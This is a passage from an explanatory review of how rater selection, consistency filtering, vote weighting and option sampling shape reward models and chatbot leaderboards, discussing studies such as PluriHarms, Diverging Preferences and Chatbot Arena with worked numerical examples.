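Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. In their detailed results, however, the 13.19 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

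For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and used the majority's answer as the label. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 labels compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. They don't give the number of prompts behind the 18.6%, so it is unclear whether the figure covers one comparison or both. They also don't report how many labels would flip after removing half the raters at random, which would change some close results too.

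Less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65, so the filter reduces the influence of more permissive raters, and a chatbot trained on the filtered ratings would probably refuse more requests. In a model covering 97 raters, race, gender, age, education, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the inconsistency, although a sample that small could miss modest differences. The filter could therefore leave the demographic mix almost unchanged while removing the more permissive view of what counts as harmful.

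It is doubtful whether those raters were really inconsistent, because no one in this part of the study answered the same question twice. The researchers sorted the prompts into topics, then divided the variation in each person's ratings within a topic by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 suggests weak or absent preferences, and a ratio near 0 suggests stable ones.

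Suppose two raters each score six prompts about drugs and six about privacy. The first scores every drug prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 30, which gives an inconsistency ratio of 0. The second reads each request and, in both topics, scores the three that seek to cause harm 90 and the three that seek to prevent it 30. This rater's ratio is about 1, despite applying a clear principle every time. Raters who recognize harmless requests within alarming topics will also tend to give lower scores overall, so the measure could link inconsistency with permissiveness even if everyone were careful.

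Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting raters this way improves reward models.

### Causes of disagreement about chatbot responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) took a more favourable view of dissenting raters in *Diverging Preferences*. They studied two datasets, MultiPref, in which four raters judged each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five did. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement, several of which could apply to the same pair.

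| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
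| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

According to Zhang and colleagues, factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes.

The table only partly supports that conclusion. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses and didn't ask the raters. Two responses can differ in length without length being the reason people disagreed. Nobody rated a pair twice, so we don't know whether raters would have given the same answers again. The sample also leaves out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, where raters are most likely to change their answers.

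Raters can also disagree because a prompt is unclear, which is neither error nor a difference in values. One user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the software and the other imitated its command line. Two raters with the same values could prefer different responses because they understood the request differently. Most of the other common causes are matters of taste, which a chatbot can often handle by adapting to each user. Disagreements over refusals are closer to the moral disagreements in the kidney survey, but they are common only in MultiPref.

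Standard reward models scored the two responses in a pair almost as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. One model, which predicted HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, scored the responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.34 points apart when each response had raters who strongly preferred it.

The researchers also tested whether a small gap in a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores could identify divided pairs. In comparisons between a divided and an undivided pair, the divided pair had the smaller gap only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every vote instead of the majority's answer didn't help. A language model trained on such scores would therefore learn to favour one side of a real dispute almost as firmly as it learns to avoid an obviously bad answer. Reward models that also estimate how much opinions vary picked out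 the divided pair 58% to 65% of the time, which is better but still unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, while Ghafouri and colleagues compared the same person's answers to the same or similar questions, so their seemingly conflicting conclusions are about different things. Estimating how much disagreement is error requires making both comparisons on the same questions.

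### How people reason about kidneys

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public, who imagined helping a hospital committee set rules for allocating kidneys. Each person judged three pairs of patients and explained their choices. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone, and participants split 14–6 on one and 12–8 on the other.

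A vote can reflect a factual belief, a value, or both. Some participants counted past drinking or smoking against a patient because they expected that person to take poor care of a new kidney, a prediction that evidence could prove wrong. Others thought people should be accountable for what they had done, which no medical evidence could refute. A survey that records only votes can't distinguish the two groups, although evidence that such patients take good care of a new kidney should change only the first group's votes.

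Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether a trait mattered while explaining their judgments. One had dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then decided it was a sign of quality of life. Six said they were unsure of some judgments. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and the interview may have prompted the changes. But these people may not have had settled preferences for a survey to measure.

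Many participants said that giving each trait a weight and adding up the results came closest to how they decided. But when asked for the weights, they could say only which traits mattered more, not by how much. Half of them also used cut-offs or other rules that a weighted sum can't represent. For instance, some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, and others counted dependants only if they were young.

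A more flexible latent score can handle those rules. It can give the same credit for one child as for three, or let the value of having dependants vary with their age. The original kidney survey gave each patient profile its own score, so it allowed such combinations.

Other rules depend on which patients are being compared, and no latent score can represent those. One participant set aside a two-year difference in waiting time because it seemed small, and went by life expectancy instead. Suppose a rater always does this for gaps of less than three years, but otherwise chooses whoever has waited longer:

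| Patient | Years waiting | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 15 |
| C | 6 | 10 |

This rater picks A over B and B over C because of the years gained, but C over A because of the four-year difference in waiting time. These votes form a cycle, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen in every pair. The rater would seem to be clicking at random, even though they would give the same answers next week. Some of what a fitted model treats as noise may therefore reflect a sensible rule that the model can't express, rather than error or a difference in values.

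### Whether measurement can come first

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers must establish whether raters' answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. This is hard to dispute for random clicks, since no voting rule can turn them into information about what people want. Basic checks are also cheap. In the researchers' example, repeating 5% of the questions adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

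One objection is that whoever decides which answers are genuine also decides whose preferences count. This objection is strongest for checks with an expected answer, such as gold-standard questions, which raters can fail because of their values. Asking the same question twice avoids this problem.

A consistency check can favour one side even if it doesn't depend on which views raters hold. Reversing all of a PluriHarms rater's scores, so that 100 becomes 0, would leave the inconsistency measure unchanged, but filtering by that measure removes mainly permissive raters. Developers therefore need to compare the views of the raters they remove with the views of those who remain. Keeping everyone isn't neutral either, because inconsistent raters already have less influence on a model fitted to the pooled ratings.

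Cut-offs for individual raters are also unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated questions per rater. If a developer uses 20 and drops anyone who repeats fewer than 15 answers, a rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time on average still has about a 20% chance of being dropped. That may be acceptable when raters are supplying evidence about a fact, but it is harder to defend when they represent the public, because elections don't require voters to prove that their opinions are stable.

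Developers can also remedy most of the problems in this section without removing any raters. Clearer instructions can prevent misreadings, and accurate information can correct a mistaken belief before the rater votes again. An "unsure" option, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, lets raters decide whether they have a preference. It could still shift the result if raters on one side are more hesitant, but that shift would come from the raters' choices rather than the developer's.

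## Who rates and which options they compare

A developer influences whose preferences count before fitting a model, by choosing who the raters are, how many votes each one gets and which options they compare. Each of these choices can change which option ranks highest, even if no rater changes their mind.

### Whose opinions reward models match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven openly available reward models with the opinions of different parts of the public. Its main source was OpinionQA, which contains 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and the answers of 60 demographic groups.

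Reward models produce scores rather than survey answers, so Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores into shares. An answer's share is *e^score* divided by the sum of *e^score* over all the answers.

The match with a group depends on how far these shares would have to move to equal the group's. Suppose a question has four answers, ordered from "very good" to "very bad". If the reward model puts its entire share on the first answer and the group splits evenly between the first two, half of the total has to move one step. The largest possible distance is three steps, so the match is 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83. Elle averaged this figure over all the questions.

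How well a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. On PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 (using a different measure of distance). But on OpinionQA, the order of groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.05 for US citizenship. The groups that the models matched best included Southerners, people with less formal education and people with incomes below $30,000. They matched some religious groups and people at the political extremes worst.

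The measure may explain part of this pattern. If a reward model gives every answer nearly the same score, it assigns each answer a nearly equal share, much as a divided group would. With four ordered answers, an even split has a match of 0.83 with a group that answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, but only 0.57 with a group that answers 85%, 10%, 5% and 0%. A reward model that scored every answer the same would therefore seem closer to the divided group. People with strong political or religious views probably agree with one another more than most people do, which could lower their match.

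Elle also tried describing the target group in the prompt, using a short autobiography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the trait with the answer filled in. The descriptions had little effect, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, and most reward models matched the group better without them. In a separate test of stereotypes, the descriptions made two reward models more likely to favour stereotyped sentences and one less likely. The tests date mostly from 2024, so newer reward models may respond differently.

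### What comes from the base model

A genuine mismatch between a reward model and a group can arise even when the developer has recruited enough of the group's members. The reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a huge amount of text, and some of what it learned from that text remains after the training on votes.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". Across ten reward models and 54 versions of the prompts, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those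 built on Gemma words about relationships. The underlying language models differed in the same way before any training on preference data.

The researchers then trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. With a second dataset, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. The gap generally shrank as the number increased, and the two models came close together at roughly 100,000. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's method may have helped preserve the original differences.

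These tests show that two developers with the same raters and votes can end up with reward models that favor different values. If a reward model fits a group badly, recruiting more raters from that group may therefore help less than expected, because the people who wrote the pretraining text also influence the scores. The tests used one-word answers, so they don't show how much the base model affects the scores of ordinary chatbot responses.

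### Training the same models on different groups' ratings

A better test of the pool's influence keeps the base model fixed and changes the raters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. Each response had 3.1 raters on average, and they disagreed in about 85% of cases.

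In a regression that accounted for the raters' other traits, men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

The researchers then took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison and trained a separate model on each group's ratings. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and repeated the experiment with seven language models. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on it than those trained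 on Black participants'.

Other experiments in the same study varied the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training method. The table shows how much lower toxicity was with the first option in each row.

| Choice | Options compared | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Women or men | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
| Disagreement | Every rating or the majority's | 0.084 |
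| Disagreement | Every rating or unanimous ratings only | 0.203 |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |

GRPO has a model generate several responses to each prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. This last comparison used ratings of both toxicity and emotional awareness, so its size isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The treatment of disagreement made the biggest difference, but it also changed the amount of data. Keeping only unanimous ratings discards about 85% of the responses, while keeping every rating provides about three times as many labels as keeping one per response. The amount of data can't fully explain the difference, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per response, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating did (0.242). Taking the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158, only slightly more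 than using a single rater's answer (0.146). One dissenting rater changes the average but usually not the majority label.

However, the experiments on disagreement don't show whether dissenting raters were better represented, because they measured whether the model became less toxic, not whether those raters were happier with it. The group comparisons also didn't measure raters' views of the trained models. Models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower for emotional awareness, but GPT-4o-mini gave those scores. Black participants had found the original responses more emotionally aware than White participants had, so they might also judge the trained models differently.

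The group results show that ratings from different people can produce measurably different models from the same starting point. But a person's group only roughly predicts what that person thinks. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

### Raters who cast more votes

Everyone in the kidney survey voted 28 times, and everyone in Ali and colleagues' experiment judged five responses. Many datasets don't require each person to give the same number of ratings. The reading-difficulty data used to test CrowdBT had an average of 20.4 votes per person, so some people must have voted more than others.

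A pooled fit weights every vote equally, so a rater who casts ten times as many votes has ten times the weight. The anonymity axiom doesn't prevent this, because it only requires that the result stay the same when raters swap ballots. If a rater with 100 votes swaps ballots with one who has 10, the combined set of votes doesn't change, so neither does the result.

Small differences in how often raters vote can change which option comes first. Let *w* be the share of votes cast by the three raters who rank A over B over C, and suppose each rater's votes are spread evenly across the pairs. Option A's average win rate is then *w*, and B's is 1 − *w*/2. When all five raters vote equally often, *w* is 0.6 and B leads by 0.7 to 0.6. If the three judge every pair four times and the other two judge every pair three times, *w* is two-thirds and the options tie. If the gap in voting frequency is any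 larger, A comes first.

One busy rater has little effect in a large pool, but a group of busy raters can outvote everyone else. If 10% of raters each cast ten times as many votes as each of the others, they cast 53% of the total. This matters if people who rate responses for a living have different views from people who try it once.

A developer can give raters equal influence by dividing the weight of each vote by the number of votes that person cast. This can make the result more or less precise, depending on why raters disagree. Suppose 1,000 raters compare the same two kinds of answer. A hundred of them vote 100 times each and the other 900 vote 10 times each, which makes 19,000 votes.

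| What lies behind the votes | Every vote has equal weight | Every rater has equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Raters share one view and waver independently each time | As precise as 19,000 votes | As precise as about 11,000 votes |
| Each rater always votes the same way | As precise as 331 raters | As precise as 1,000 raters |

Giving each rater equal weight discards evidence if disagreement is error. But if disagreement reflects lasting values, a person's hundredth vote adds nothing new about the population, and equal weighting triples the effective sample size. It also removes any bias that arises because raters who vote more often hold different views.

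### How often each option appears

The earlier proof that a pooled fit ranks options by Borda score assumed that every pair gets the same number of votes. Suppose instead that a developer picks the two options in each pair independently, choosing option *z* with probability μ_z. The condition for the best fit then becomes

$$\sum_z \mu_z\,\sigma(u_x-u_z)=\sum_z \mu_z\,p_{xz}$$

Both sums include *x* itself, as a tie worth ½. As in the earlier proof, the fitted order is the same as the order of the right-hand side. The right-hand side is the weighted Borda score that *Distortion of AI Alignment* uses, which is the average of an option's win rates, weighted by how often each opponent appears.

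In the five-rater example, let *c* be the probability of drawing C, and let A and B be equally likely otherwise. A wins 60% of its votes against both B and C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C. Their scores are

$$\text{A: } (1-c)\,\frac{0.5+0.6}{2}+0.6c=0.55+0.05c$$

$$\text{B: } (1-c)\,\frac{0.4+0.5}{2}+c=0.45+0.55c$$

| Probability of drawing C | A's score | B's score | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
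| 0 | 0.550 | 0.450 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.555 | 0.505 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.560 | 0.560 | Tie |
| 1/3 | 0.567 | 0.633 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.580 | 0.780 | B |

When C is rare, most votes compare A with B directly, and the three-person majority decides the outcome. As C becomes more common, the other two raters gain influence. They vote for B over C and for C over A, while the majority prefers both A and B to C.

Whoever generates the options can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. In RLHF, raters usually compare responses written by a language model, so *c* depends on that model's tendencies and instructions. Near-copies of a response also raise the share of comparisons that involve it. In their experiment, Ali and colleagues chose the range of views that raters would see. According to the paper's extended version, they generated some responses without an instruction and others with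 one of four instructions, which told the model to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, or with a focus on promoting equality.

The fitted ranking also depends on which options the developer pairs. Suppose half of the comparisons are between A and B and the other half are between A and C. With no direct comparisons between B and C, the fit can rank them only by their results against A. Each won 40% of its votes against A, so the fit puts A first and ties B with C, even though all five raters prefer B to C.

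### Chatbot leaderboards

Public chatbot leaderboards face the same issue. On Chatbot Arena, a user submits a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed chatbots and picks the better one. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), the site fits one Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the chatbots by their scores. It includes new and highly ranked chatbots in more comparisons than others.

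This would be sensible if users agreed about quality and their votes differed only by chance. Bradley–Terry accounts for the strength of each opponent, which is why Zermelo devised it for tournaments with uneven schedules. Under that assumption, extra votes on a new model would make its score more precise without biasing the other scores.

But people use chatbots for different tasks. Suppose A, B and C are chatbots and their users are divided in the same way as the five raters. If C is new and the site raises its share of draws from 10% to 30%, B overtakes A, although neither chatbot has changed. Favouring highly ranked models can have the opposite effect, because once C settles at the bottom, the site shows it less often, which helps A. On a real leaderboard with many models, a single newcomer would usually have a much smaller effect.

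The site's operators could cancel the effect of the extra comparisons by giving less weight to votes on pairs that appear more often. They would still have to decide which mix of opponents the ranking should reflect. *Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves open how this kind of sampling affects leaderboards in practice. Its distortion bounds concern worst cases and don't show that any published ranking is wrong.

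### What each remedy assumes

The right way to fix a skewed rater pool depends on what the raters are for. Coyne distinguishes a representative pool, which roughly mirrors the population, from a diverse one, which contains a wide range of relevant differences. If raters are supposed to extend the designers' judgement, the pool needs to be neither. If they are supplying evidence about possible harms, diversity matters more, because people in different situations notice different dangers. Twenty people who use screen readers may spot a problem that a representative sample of a hundred would miss. A representative pool is best suited to measuring public opinion or giving the public authority over the result.

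Recruiting a representative sample of raters fits the view that every person's vote should count equally, but it doesn't guarantee a minority any share of the outcome. Someone who wants to count strength of preference may object to it, because a few people, like the low-income students in the grant example, can have much more at stake than the general public.

Reweighting the votes is cheaper than recruiting again. About 19% of Ali and colleagues' participants described themselves as conservative or rather conservative. If the share in the population were 38%, their votes would need a weight of 2 and everyone else's a weight of 0.77. Reweighting assumes that the conservatives in the pool think like those outside it, and this kind of assumption is risky for small groups. Only six participants were American Indian or Alaska Native, so any weight for that group would apply to the opinions of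 just six people.

The choice of weights also depends on the goal. Matching population shares is an attempt to give each person one vote. Giving every group the same total weight favours minorities. With two groups, each member of a 10% minority would count nine times as much as each member of the 90% majority. Coyne points to "jury learning", which makes the choice explicit by having the developer model each rater separately and then decide which groups should determine the answer, and in what proportions.

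Comparing every pair of options equally often makes sense for a developer who already accepts Borda's rule. In the five-rater example, it puts B first. It isn't neutral, because the result still depends on which options are on the list. If raters are estimating one right answer and the model of their mistakes is correct, this balance is unnecessary, and a developer would do better to collect votes where the scores are least certain.

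Majority-rule methods don't need balance either. Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries use the share of votes within each pair, so with enough votes on every pair, both put A first however often C appears. Collecting that many votes is practical for a leaderboard with a few dozen chatbots. But a language model has so many possible responses that raters will never see most pairs, and the developer has to predict the missing votes from the pairs raters did see.
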